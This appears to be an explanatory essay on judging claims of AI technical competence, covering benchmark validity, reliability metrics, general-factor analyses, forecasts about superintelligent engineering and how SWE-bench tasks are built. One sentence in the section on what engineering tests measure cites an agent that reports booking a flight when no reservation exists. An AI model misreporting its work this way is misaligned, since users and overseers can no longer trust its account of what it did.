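# How to Evaluate Claims That AI Systems Are Technically Competent

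## What does it mean to say that an AI system is technically competent?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is technically competent if it can produce technical work that meets the requirements for that work, under stated conditions and with stated reliability. The work may be a repaired program, a circuit, a machine part or a set of structural calculations. Companies that build AI systems often claim that their products are technically competent, and commentators repeat or dispute these claims. Both usually use words like "expert" or "engineer" that don't specify what the system did, what help it had, or how often it succeeded.

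Most of these systems contain a language model, a neural network that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and code, then produces new text, code or commands on request. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a simulator or a design program. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. Evaluators compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. An artifact is the file or object that an agent hands in, such as a code patch or a computer-aided design (CAD) model. The grader is the program or person that decides whether the artifact passes.

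Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. It inflates the model's score, as a leaked exam paper inflates a student's mark. To avoid this, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a testing program in July 2026 with datasets that developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

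### From a loose claim to a testable one

No experiment could refute the claim "this model is an expert engineer" as it stands, because its defender can always reply that the experiment used the wrong tools or the wrong kind of engineering. The claim becomes testable once someone specifies five parts. The example below concerns a modest job, choosing a steel beam that rests on a support at each end.

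| Part of the claim | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, harness and tools | A named model version, run as an agent with a terminal, a structural-analysis program and a catalogue of steel sections |
| Tasks | The kind and range of work | Floor beams with spans of 3 to 8 metres, drawn at random from an engineering firm's past jobs |
| Conditions | Time, information and help | A written load specification, thirty minutes, no human help, no sight of the firm's own solution |
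| Standard of success | What passes, and who decides | An independent program recomputes stress and sag and finds both within the building code's limits |
| Reliability | How often it passes | At least 95 of 100 first attempts |

The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original. Supporting the broader claim would require testing a wider range of work. The system has to include the harness because a test of an agent measures the harness and the model working together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. Engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote the guide for teams that build agents.

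*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) also recommends writing the claim down before choosing the test. Under its approach, the evaluator first decides whether the claim concerns a criterion or a construct. In the beam example, the criterion is an outcome that a grader can check, such as whether a beam stays within its limits, while "engineering ability" is a construct, an abstract quality that any test can measure only indirectly.

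Loose claims of competence most often omit reliability. A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators give it several attempts at each task and must choose how to count successes. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that all *k* succeed, called pass^k, is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 75 percent and three attempts, pass@k is about 98 percent and pass^k is about 42 percent. The higher figure is fair if someone can easily identify a successful attempt, for example by running a trustworthy set of checks. The lower figure matters when every attempt will be used, as when a client receives three beams and installs all of them.

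An average can hide the same difference. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary model that attempts ten tasks four times each. In one case, the model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. In another, it solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four. Either pattern can produce 24 successes in 40 attempts, an average of 60 percent. The model can do a known set of tasks unsupervised in the first case, but someone must check all its work in the second.

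### What a test of engineering measures

Tasks also differ in how much of the job they contain. A model may know a fact, such as that a beam loaded at its middle bends most there. It may solve a set exercise, in which an examiner has already chosen the loads, the formula and the form of the answer. To produce a working design, the model also has to choose a section from the catalogue, and the design has to pass an independent calculation. Even a design that passes may be useless to the person who ordered it, because the beam does not fit the columns, the supplier does not stock it, or the drawing leaves out the bolts. Success at one of these levels is weak evidence of success at the next. The agent's own report of success is even weaker evidence. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the airline's database may contain no reservation.

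Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. A multiple-choice exam on beam theory can have low construct validity. If it asks for the largest bending moment in a beam of span *L* with a load *P* at its middle, a model can pick the right option, *PL*/4, from memory.

Suppose a client now needs an actual steel beam, 4 metres long, to carry a load of 10 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of one tonne. The formula gives a moment of 10 kilonewton-metres. If the allowable stress is 160 newtons per square millimetre, the beam needs a section modulus (a measure of the cross-section's resistance to bending stress) of at least 62.5 cubic centimetres. A common profile 140 millimetres deep has about 77, so it is strong enough. But its sag, *PL*³/48*EI*, where *E* is the stiffness of steel and *I* describes the shape of the section, is about 12.3 millimetres.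 A usual limit for floors is the span divided by 360, or 11.1 millimetres, so the beam sags too much. Its own weight, sideways buckling and the connections at its ends still need to be checked.

The exam works as a test of recall, but it doesn't show that a system that knows beam theory can design beams that do their job. NIST lists this mismatch between what people claim about a system and what the benchmark measured as an open problem in AI measurement. Psychologists, who developed the idea of construct validity for personality tests and other psychological tests, divide the problem into smaller questions. Does the exam cover every important part of beam design (content validity)? Do high scorers go on to design sound beams (predictive validity)? Does the score reflect skill with beams rather than, say, skill at multiple-choice exams (discriminant validity)?

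Employers reasonably accept exam results from people. But Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, observe that inferences from human tests depend on background assumptions about how humans work, and that there is no prior reason to extend those assumptions to language models. A graduate who can recite the formula has usually also drawn beams and had a teacher correct the drawings, but a model's correct answer doesn't imply similar practice.

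### How well benchmarks meet the demand

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for these weaknesses in published benchmarks. From 46,114 articles published at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences from 2018 to 2024, they kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both a benchmark and language models. After comparing a small language model's choices with human labels on a sample of 50 articles, they used the model to screen out irrelevant ones, which left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers selected 445 of these and answered 21 questions about each, covering the ability the benchmark targeted, its tasks, its scoring rule and its makers' conclusions.

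Almost every article had a weakness. Most (78.2 percent) defined the ability in question, but the reviewers classed 47.8 percent of those definitions as contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some (12.3 percent) took all their tasks from readily available datasets, and another 27.0 percent took some of theirs that way. To show why this is a problem, Bean and colleagues use the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Just over half of the articles (53.4 percent) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

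Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 61 to 79 percent. Another model that passes 75 may rank higher without being better, although a task-by-task comparison could show a real difference.

The eight recommendations follow from the faults. Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to measure and keep other abilities, such as following an awkward answer format, from affecting the score. They should choose tasks that represent the whole range of that ability and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. They should guard against contamination by testing for it and holding some tasks back. They should also report statistical uncertainty, study the errors that models make, and argue openly for the benchmark's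 validity. By these standards, GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, is generally valid for grade-school mathematics. But it has probably become contaminated over time, and its scores need more careful interpretation when used as evidence of "logical reasoning".

The percentages depend on how reviewers coded the articles, and their agreement was moderate when they coded 46 of them twice (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and only 5.7 percent of it covers code generation. The review is therefore good evidence about academic practice up to 2024, but much weaker evidence about recent tests of engineering agents.

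### Competence and performance

Even a valid test records only what a system did on one occasion. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the observed behaviour. Millière and Rathkopf apply this distinction to machines, defining performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Technical competence, as defined at the outset, is more practical because it refers to stated conditions rather than ideal ones. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail from anxiety despite knowing the subject. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this distinction that a single test can neither establish a capacity nor disprove it.

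Researchers can easily make a model fail without meaning to, through the way they set up a test. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf describe, people did better than language models on the grammar of sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. A model can also fail a problem when it must answer immediately, but solve it when it can use more computation to write out its reasoning first.

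Success on a test can be as misleading as failure. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes models that seemed to judge whether one sentence follows from another but were relying on the words the two shared. When test makers removed that pattern, the models' accuracy could drop to chance. Similarly, a coding agent that fixes a bug by remembering the published solution has not shown that it could work out the solution itself.

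A developer could abuse this distinction by blaming every failure on the test, and so protect any claim. Millière and Rathkopf limit this excuse with two conditions. The obstacle blamed for the failure must actually lower performance, which an experimenter can check by removing it, and it must be independent of the ability being tested. Whether it is independent depends on the claim. If an agent calculates the right beam but cannot save it in the required CAD format, the format problem is independent of the ability to do structural analysis, but not of the ability to deliver CAD models. Even when an obstacle is independent, a firm whose own working conditions trigger the failure gains little from an ability that appears only under better conditions.

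### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task doesn't show intelligence. By his argument, even if an agent passes the beam test without a shortcut, we can't conclude that it is intelligent and could therefore design a bridge. He distinguishes skill from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and reserves the word "intelligence" for that efficiency. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get similar practice on tasks unknown in advance, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up with more skill.

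His reason is that developers can "buy" skill by building knowledge of the task into the system by hand or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. In the extreme case, a system could be a table that stores millions of game situations, each with a good move, and answers any new situation with the move for the most similar stored one. Given enough data, such a table could play any video game well, but it would be useless at everything else. In building Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, IBM learned how to make a machine for chess and similar board games. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years of simulated play, but within days of its public release ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

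We can infer intelligence from skill in people because they have to learn their skills. A strong chess player must have used a general ability to learn the game, and could have used that ability to learn something else. A machine may have acquired its skill at chess without having such a general ability.

Technical competence is skill in Chollet's sense, and he grants that task performance is the right measure if and only if people just want the system to do the task as specified. How the agent acquired its skill hardly matters for the narrow claim about floor beams, but it matters a lot for the claim "expert engineer", because people hire experts partly for jobs that nobody foresaw. A claim that broad needs evidence from tasks the developer could not have prepared for.

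Chollet presents his definition of intelligence as one useful definition among several. He built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, to put it into practice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle rather than intelligence in general. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard go further in *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), finding that "intelligence" is too unstable to use as a standard for evaluating models and that scores on intelligence benchmarks are a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. They recommend directly measuring how broadly and reliably a model performs.

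## Does high general intelligence imply practical technical skill?

Among people, general intelligence predicts skill at work, though less strongly than many assume. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, explains why. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later research, which has found the same pattern in many populations. One general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in test scores. Separately constructed sets of tests give values of *g* that correlate above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

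The pattern has more than one possible explanation. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern could arise without any such thing, if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. Suppose people have a thousand independent abilities and each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 of their 500 abilities, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests would show a general factor that accounts for about 55 percent of the variation, much like the real one, although nobody in this example has a general ability. Krakauer calls the statistical regularity "psychometric *g*" and a single underlying cause "psychological *g*". The evidence for psychometric *g* is strong, but psychologists still argue about psychological *g*.

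### General ability and job performance

An employer can use *g* to predict performance without knowing what causes it. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. It estimated a correlation of 0.51 between job performance and general mental ability, the field's usual name for *g*. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31.

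A worker who scores one standard deviation above the mean on the test has scored higher than about 84 percent of people. If test scores and job performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.51 gives this worker a 72 percent chance of doing the job better than average. A correlation of 0.31 gives a 63 percent chance. Without the test score, the estimate would be 50 percent.

The two estimates differ mainly because of a statistical correction. Researchers can compare test scores with job performance only for people who have the job. If a firm hires the top half of its applicants by test score, the standard deviation of its employees' scores is only 60 percent of that of its applicants' scores, so the correlation among employees understates the correlation among applicants. Statisticians call this range restriction. Correcting for it in this example raises the observed correlation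 by roughly two-thirds.

But many of the studies gave the test to people whom firms had already hired by some other method, such as an interview. That method narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that people who interview well also do well on the test. Sackett and colleagues found no pair of selection methods that correlated much above 0.50. At that level, the standard deviation of test scores stays at 90 percent or more of its original value unless the firm hires fewer than one applicant in ten. The right correction for these studies is therefore usually below 10 percent, yet earlier researchers applied one large correction to every study. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* points out that readers could not easily notice this because Schmidt and Hunter published only corrected values.

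Other psychologists reject the lower figure, arguing that range restriction hides part of the relation, that Sackett and colleagues in effect leave most studies uncorrected, and that a fair estimate must account for the complexity of each job. Studies from this century give an even lower corrected value of about 0.22. Whichever figure is right, most of the variation in job performance remains unexplained, since even a correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of it.

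General mental ability is also an imperfect predictor of performance on practical tests. Some employers use work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, and Schmidt and Hunter reported a correlation of 0.38 between general mental ability and performance on these. An employer can learn something about whether an applicant can design beams from an intelligence test, but will learn more by asking the applicant to design one.

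### Why the human result may not carry over to machines

Everyone in these studies had a job or was applying for one, and most of the engineers would have had years of training. General ability helps predict which trained engineers will do better than others, but it doesn't give an untrained person the skill. A brilliant historian can't design a bridge, but can learn how. Chollet doubts that a machine's skill is evidence of the same ability to learn.

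AI models also differ from one another in different ways than people do. People in a psychologist's sample are more or less independent of one another, but AI developers build each model to improve on the last, train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and know which benchmarks customers will look at. Krakauer points out that all of these can make scores rise together, for reasons that have no counterpart in human testing. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that researchers can predict much of a language model's performance from its size, which nobody can do for people. He concludes that theories of human intelligence and their accompanying statistical models need changes before anyone applies them to machines.

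People and language models can fail the same test for different reasons. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three tests that psychologists use on patients. In one, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening a box that cannot contain one. The 11 human participants mainly had trouble remembering what they had opened, and scored about 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their moves. The language models always had that record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version when they had to read the boxes from an image. The score of GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers described the same boxes in text as well.

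A person who can solve a puzzle from a written description can almost certainly solve it from a picture, so an examiner needs to test only one. With a model, the examiner has to test both, because it may solve the puzzle in one form and fail in the other. This matters in engineering, where much of the information is in drawings.

### A single dimension in benchmark scores

Despite these differences, AI models' scores show a general factor of their own. This factor, general capability, is the common dimension along which scores on many different tests rise and fall together. Researchers usually look for it with principal component analysis, which treats each model as a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark. With two benchmarks, the points form a cloud on a flat sheet, and if models that score well on one also score well on the other, the cloud is long and thin. The first principal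 component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores. The second component is the longest remaining direction at right angles to the first, and so on.

Each component accounts for a share of the total variance, a standard measure of spread. If *K* benchmarks all vary equally and every pair correlates at *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. With ten benchmarks, that share is 10 percent if they are uncorrelated and 100 percent if they correlate perfectly. A large first component therefore describes high correlations but cannot explain them, for the reason Thomson gave about people.

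Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, ran this analysis in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, using its own collection of scores. It included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with scores on at least eight of them. The first component captured about half the variance and gave similar positive weights to very different tests: 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 0.24 for CadEval (computer-aided design), and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified (software repair). So models that answer science questions well also tend to do better at CAD and at fixing programs. Epoch filled in many models' missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make the data look a little more one-dimensional than they are.

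The second component was much smaller, and only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with random data. Its largest positive weights were on tests in which an agent does office tasks or operates a computer, and its largest negative weights were on tests of video understanding, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. The analyst who found it couldn't say what it represented until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, and the five with the lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and its models were better at that kind of work, and worse at mathematics, than their general capability would suggest.

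Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general capability based on 41 benchmarks. Epoch works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that were tested on several of them, and a model gets a higher ECI by doing well on harder benchmarks. This lets Epoch compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch publishes separate versions for software engineering and mathematics, which suggests that it doesn't think one number suits every purpose.

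Epoch AI compared models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and a mixed category. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. These correlations are high by the standards of human job performance. But if we treat 0.68 as an ordinary correlation, knowing a model's score on one benchmark reduces the uncertainty about its score on a benchmark in another category by only a little over a quarter.

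Other collections of scores show a stronger common factor. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Every benchmark correlated strongly with that factor. They took this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

The largest data set comes closest to engineering, at least in name. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, studied the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 multiple-choice questions in 56 school, university and professional subjects. The median correlation between two subjects was 0.916. The researchers estimated a general trait for each model and compared the ranking it produced with the ranking in each subject:

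| Subject | Rank correlation with the general trait |
|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 1.000 |
| College computer science | 0.972 |
| Electrical engineering | 0.962 |
| College physics | 0.928 |
| Machine learning | 0.847 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

The electrical engineering questions are multiple choice, with four options each, so they test the same kind of knowledge as the beam exam in the previous section and don't involve designing a circuit. A high general ranking therefore doesn't prove that a model is a capable electrical engineer, whatever the figure for that subject. The sample also exaggerates the agreement between subjects, because about 98 percent of the models are variants that hobbyists and small developers made from a few base models, and variants of the same base model tend to share the same strengths. Even so, the models' ranking in college mathematics differs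 from their general ranking.

These correlations measure how models compare with one another, which doesn't establish technical competence because competence depends on whether the work meets its requirements. Suppose a test of beam design becomes much harder and every model's score drops by 40 points. The test's correlation with every other benchmark stays the same, although far fewer beams now pass. The most generally capable model may well be the best beam designer available and still produce beams that no engineer would accept.

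### How release dates and model size affect the correlation

Range restriction lowers correlations in studies of employees because firms hire from only part of the range. Collections of AI scores often have the opposite problem because they include models from several years, and the newer models are better at almost everything.

Scores on two unrelated skills, such as writing legal summaries and laying out circuit boards, can correlate across models because developers improve both over time. For example, the average score on each skill might rise by 20 points a year, with releases spread evenly over three years. Each model's score on each skill might also vary independently around the average for its date, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The release dates then have a variance of 3²/12, or 0.75, so the rising averages give the two skills a shared variance of 20² × 0.75, or 300. Each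 skill has another 100 of its own, so the correlation is 300/(300 + 100), or 0.75.

The correlation in this hypothetical example is higher than Epoch AI's median for benchmarks from different categories. Yet among models released on the same day, a high score for legal summaries would not help predict a model's score for circuit boards. The correlation would fall to 0.25 if the sample covered only one year of releases, and below 0.1 if it covered six months. Epoch AI's real benchmarks also cover different ranges of release dates. Its time-horizon scores, which measure the length of task a model can complete by how long the task takes a skilled human, cover models from 2019 to 2025. Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Its benchmark on understanding long stories includes only models released since December 2024, whose rankings are more likely to differ from test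 to test.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science. Before the adjustment, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and repeated the analysis on the differences from the line. The first component's share fell to 77 percent, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71. The trend over time had inflated the general factor, but most of it remained after the adjustment.

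He also argues that the factor is weakening as developers specialise. The first component's share was 92 percent among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among seven released in the following six months. Both samples are very small. The average score also rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods, and correlations can weaken because scores bunch together near the top of a test.

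Krakauer's claim that developers gain one ability at the expense of another needs more caution, because his method produces some negative correlation automatically. After subtracting the general factor from each model's scores, he found that models with unusually good results in graduate science had unusually bad results in school arithmetic (a correlation of −0.80) and programming (−0.68). Once a model's general level is removed, its remaining highs and lows must roughly cancel out. The remainders on five benchmarks will therefore have an average correlation near −0.25 whether or not a trade-off exists, and the average in his data was −0.24.

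Model size has a similar effect to time. Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of language and reasoning puzzles. The average correlation between two sets was 0.64. Larger models, which have more adjustable numbers (parameters), did better on all the puzzles. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation fell to 0.48. He argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size, and that treating it as an ability is a mistake.

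His data support a weaker conclusion. Size explained a little under half of the variation in his general factor. The single dominant factor also split into three once he adjusted the scores for their tendency to rise with ability in an S-shaped curve. Including size made little difference to this split. The three factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent of the shared variance without size, and 41, 36 and 14 percent with it. More fundamentally, if making a model larger improves it at everything, size may cause a real general ability, and finding the cause of an ability doesn't show that the ability is an illusion.

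### One deep ability or many separate ones

A general factor remains after these corrections, but there is no agreed explanation for it. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer can only make the model better or worse at everything at once. In the "contingent" world, models have many distinct abilities, and a developer has to improve each one separately. Scores still rise together in this world because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for the work of improving every ability.

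Benchmark scores look much the same whether an AI system's skills are separate or come from a general ability, and AI has at times fitted each description. AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, was better than any human player and could do nothing else. A few years later, developers trained language models only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, and these models overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

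Which of the two explanations is right affects how to judge a model's technical competence. In the deep world, an engineering firm could expect a more generally capable new model to be better than the old one at designing pumps, even if the developer had never thought about pumps. In the contingent world, the firm would have to ask whether anyone had trained the model on pump design or something close to it. The two worlds should also produce different evidence.

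| Evidence | One deep ability | Many separately trained abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training in one skill, such as programming | Scores on unrelated tasks also rise | Scores on unrelated tasks hardly change |
| A new test of an unusual skill that was absent from training | Models rank much as they do on general capability | The ranking has little to do with general capability |
| A branch of engineering with few paying customers | Skill rises along with everything else | Skill lags until someone pays for the training |

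Claudiness counts slightly in favour of the contingent world. Anthropic worked hard on software agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Models that do well at a command line but badly in graphical software show a similar unevenness. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on industry-specific training material somewhat stronger evidence, since they would not need to buy material for each industry if one ability covered them all. But it admits that this spending is also compatible with good transfer between tasks. Training a model on accounting material, for example, might also improve its engineering.

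Epoch suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and seeing whether the results follow general capability, along the lines of the table's second row. This is hard because outsiders don't know what developers put into the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention than those on which they do well, so the examples people remember are a biased sample.

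The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted come fairly close to this design. Across ten models, the combined score on their three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict. But one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with that average and at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's visual puzzles. This kind of visual reasoning may be separate from general capability. However, the 0.87 comes from only six models, and the pattern puzzles are a famous intelligence test that could easily be in the models' training data.

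An experiment would be more convincing than these correlations. A developer could take two copies of one model, give the first extra training in circuit design and the second the same amount on material it had already learned, and test both on structural calculations. If the first copy did clearly better, the skill would have transferred. Kearns acknowledges that his analysis cannot establish causes because he only observed finished models, and the same limit applies to every factor analysis described here.

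Skill at one task probably carries over to others, but only in part. Epoch AI accepts that some generalisation surely happens, and treats Claudiness as a possible sign of its limits. It also notes that even if skills didn't generalise at all, developers could keep improving their models across the board with enough money, computing power and training data. General progress would then depend on continued investment in every field, including the small ones.

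### Superintelligence, nanotechnology and starships

Some forecasters extend the inference from intelligence to technical skill beyond today's models, arguing that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human expert, could quickly build technologies that are now science fiction. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes a version of this argument by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In her account, a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent new technologies radically faster than people can, and within a year or two would probably have spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, which builds materials and machines molecule by molecule.

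Epoch divides the argument into two steps. First, once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, they improve very quickly and far surpass human experts. Epoch has studied this step and considers it quite plausible. Second, enough of these systems could develop these technologies within a couple of years. The second step assumes that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main constraint on technology.

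Epoch objects that some technologies are much harder to build than others. A nuclear weapon is harder to make than an axe, no matter who makes it. Unless superintelligent systems can do more or less anything, the time they need will depend on what they are trying to build. Forecasters have thought hard about how capable future AI systems might be, but few have tried to work out how hard it would be to build a starship.

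Suppose human engineers would need thirty years to develop a technology, with twenty spent on design and calculation and ten on experiments that can't be hurried, such as waiting to see whether a material cracks. AI systems that think a hundred times faster would cut the first part to about ten weeks, but the experiments would still take ten years, so the whole project would take about a third as long. If the systems could replace most of the experiments with accurate simulation, or run them all at once, the project could finish much sooner. Whether they could do so depends on the physics of the material and the equipment available, as well as on their intelligence.

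Epoch therefore proposes a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose one technology and define it exactly. Its example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State the assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers exist, how fast they run, how much computing power each needs and what machines they control in the physical world.
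3. Estimate how long these workers would take, or what resources they would need.

The proposal builds on an older method called exploratory engineering, in which a researcher uses known physics to work out whether some future technology is possible and how people might build it. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg did this for self-copying probes, starting from a design published in the 1980s and a procedure for taking planets apart. They concluded that within decades humanity could launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. Epoch wants researchers to add explicit assumptions about AI to such work and then vary them. It knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks.

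Epoch considers three objections, one of which is that people have already done this research. Economists have estimated how advanced AI would affect growth, but their estimates of economic output don't indicate when molecular nanotechnology would arrive. Others have pointed out that a fruit fly population can double in days, which shows that physical things can multiply very fast but is weak evidence about factories run by AI.

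Epoch cites past successes to answer another objection, that the future is too uncertain for such calculations to be useful. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that a rocket could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. In his equation, a rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. Getting into orbit takes a gain of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning liquid hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the fuelled rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much as the empty one, which is difficult but possible. A gunpowder rocket, with an exhaust speed of roughly 1 kilometre per second, would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much fuelled as empty. Tsiolkovsky could therefore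 rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid hydrogen and oxygen without building anything.

Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before the first one was launched. Epoch admits that it chose cases like this one because they succeeded, and that counting all the failed attempts might make the record look much worse. It adds that the task is easier than ordinary forecasting, because the researcher only has to show that a workable route exists, not name the year.

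The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch suggests instead modelling a billion weaker AI systems, each about as good as the best human experts at nearly all mental work. If a researcher can show that these systems could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could surely do so too, even if no one can say how.

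This reply works well only if the calculation shows that a billion expert-level systems would succeed. If it shows that they would fail, smarter systems might still find a way, so the result would not refute the forecast. The forecast's defenders would at least have to say what smarter systems could do that the experts could not, perhaps get by with fewer experiments or find a route that takes less work. Epoch offers no estimate of its own for nanotechnology or starships, so Cotra's timetable still lacks a calculation of how much work either technology would take.

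## How is programming skill tested, and what does a pass show?

Programming is the easiest branch of engineering to test automatically because a grader can run the submitted code and see what it does. This is partly why AI developers usually quote programming benchmark scores when they announce a new model.

Many of these benchmarks consist of short exercises. The model reads a description of a function, such as one that finds the longest word in a sentence, and writes it from scratch. The grader runs the function on several inputs and checks the results. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, object that this hardly resembles an engineer's work, which involves changing large existing programs. An engineer has to find the right place among hundreds of files, understand what other people wrote there, and change it without breaking the parts that depend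 on it.

### From a repaired bug to a test task

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, comes closer to this work by reusing repairs programmers have already made. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Each program there has a repository, which holds its files and their change history. Users report faults by writing issues. Anyone with a repair can submit it as a pull request, a proposal to change particular lines, and the program's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version.

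One task concerns Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its login function searched the database for a user even when nobody had entered a username. The process that turns this repair into a test has five steps:

1. The benchmark's makers collect a merged pull request and the issue it resolved. The Django repair added two lines that make the function stop at once if the username or password is missing.
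2. They check that the pull request also added or changed tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check the result.
3. They roll the repository back to its state just before the repair.
4. The agent receives the old repository and the text of the issue, but not the repair or the new tests. It explores the files, edits them and hands in a patch, a list of lines to add and remove.
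5. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone. For Django, such a test could call the login function without a username and check that no search takes place. "Pass-to-pass" tests worked before the repair and must still work after it.

The agent passes only if every test in both groups passes. Unlike a short exercise, the task starts from a fault that a real user reported, and the agent has to find where it is in the program. The pass-to-pass tests also catch some of the damage a careless repair can do.

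### What SWE-bench Verified contains

Some of the original tasks were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected valid repairs. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three per task, and kept 500. The resulting set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure for new models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

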